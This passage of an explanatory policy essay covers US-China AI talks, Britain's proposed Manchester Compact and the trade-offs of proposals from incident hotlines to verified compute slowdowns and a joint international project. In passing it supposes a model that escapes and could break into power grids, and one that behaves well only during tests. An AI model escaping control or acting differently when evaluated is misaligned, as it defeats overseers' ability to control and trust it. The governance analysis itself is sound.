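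In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep people in control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That could eventually lead to common safety tests. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan).

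The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November may be narrower than it first sounded. Bessent referred to "any military decisions" in one phrase but only to "major military actions" in another, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The narrower version might exclude a clash between a few drones, which could start a flash war. Either version would be hard to check, because an outsider watching a missile cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

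That same week, the United States tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. That may be true of a promise that requires little of either side, but China would be very unlikely to accept a limit on computing power that froze its stock of chips while American controls were keeping that stock small.

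As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and a loosely worded understanding on military AI. They have not announced any way to check what the other is doing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year to negotiate a global agreement on AI and has presented Britain as an impartial mediator. On 30 November, Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

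Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would ask countries to ensure that people can intervene in what AI systems do, to report incidents, and to have independent experts check that systems are safe (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

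The main obstacle to agreed limits is the United States, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The G20 works by consensus and cannot force its members to act, so Britain would have to weaken the text until the United States could accept it. China's president, Xi Jinping, may be easier to persuade. In Shenzhen, he called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

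G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). At the pace of AI progress METR has measured, a compact that Britain drafts around the models of 2026 could also be out of date before anyone signs it.

### What different proposals ask of states

Proposals for cooperation range from a phone call to a shared laboratory. Those that would restrain a race more would also require each country to reveal more to the others.

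| Proposal | What states would do | What they would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices and hotlines | Warn each other about dangerous events | Very little |
| Shared safety research | Exchange ways to test and control AI | Very little |
| Common standards | Require the same tests before release | Whether companies ran the tests honestly |
| Verified slowdown | Limit how much computing power goes into new models | Chips, data centres and how companies use them |
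| Joint international project | Build the most advanced AI together and ban it elsewhere | The same, in every country able to build it |

Incident notices take little effort, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. The best argument against relying on notices is that governments will be tempted to withhold the most important ones. If the United States warned China that an American model had escaped and could break into power grids, it would also reveal that such a model existed. A government might keep quiet and hope to fix the problem first. Even so, a channel that carried only some of the warnings would be better than no channel.

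Shared safety research could help both countries, since neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. But some safety methods also make AI more useful. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A country that shared such a method might help its rival catch up. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) suggests verification methods as one of the more suitable subjects for joint work. The countries would need to trust those methods anyway before using them on each other.

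With common standards, a cautious company would have less to fear from a careless foreign rival. But each government would probably certify its own companies, and would have reason to pass a model that it wanted on the market. Independent checks of the kind Burnham proposes would help with this conflict of interest, but not with the possibility that a model behaves well only during tests.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) proposes a verified slowdown, which would deal with the race directly by giving every developer more time. But a country that cheated could gain a great deal, and it might not need a huge secret data centre, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued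 for four years, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,600, and inspectors looking for huge data centres would miss it.

A treaty could lower its limits as algorithms improved, but they would soon cover fairly ordinary hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows how strict the limits might have to be. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, so anyone with fewer chips could do little harm in secret for some time. But thousands of universities and companies own at least that many. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms,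 which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

This objection is serious, but a slowdown could still be useful. Developers need computing power to test new algorithms, so limits on chips should also slow the improvements that would let a cheating country get round them. Countries that kept to the agreement would still own their chips and could restart work if they discovered cheating. If one country secretly ran 2,000 chips while another had a million under seal, the second could restart with 500 times as much computing power. The cheating country would have to gain a decisive advantage before then. A slowdown is therefore safer if states begin it while AGI still needs enormous data centres than if they wait until a few thousand chips are enough.

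A joint project would go furthest. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes that a single international body be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This body would have no rival to beat, so it could take as long as it needed. But whoever controlled it might gain the same overwhelming power that people fear a winning country would have. A member could also leave with a copy of the weights and everything it had learned from the others. The United States would give up the most by joining, as it would have under the Baruch Plan, and its government already objects to much weaker forms of international control.

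Governments could start testing ways to check each other's hardware before they agreed on any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify a treaty that both countries had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. Both countries ratified it in 1990. The United States and China could try something similar. Each could open a data centre that it didn't mind showing and ask the other's engineers to find a few hundred missing chips or a training run hidden in the records.
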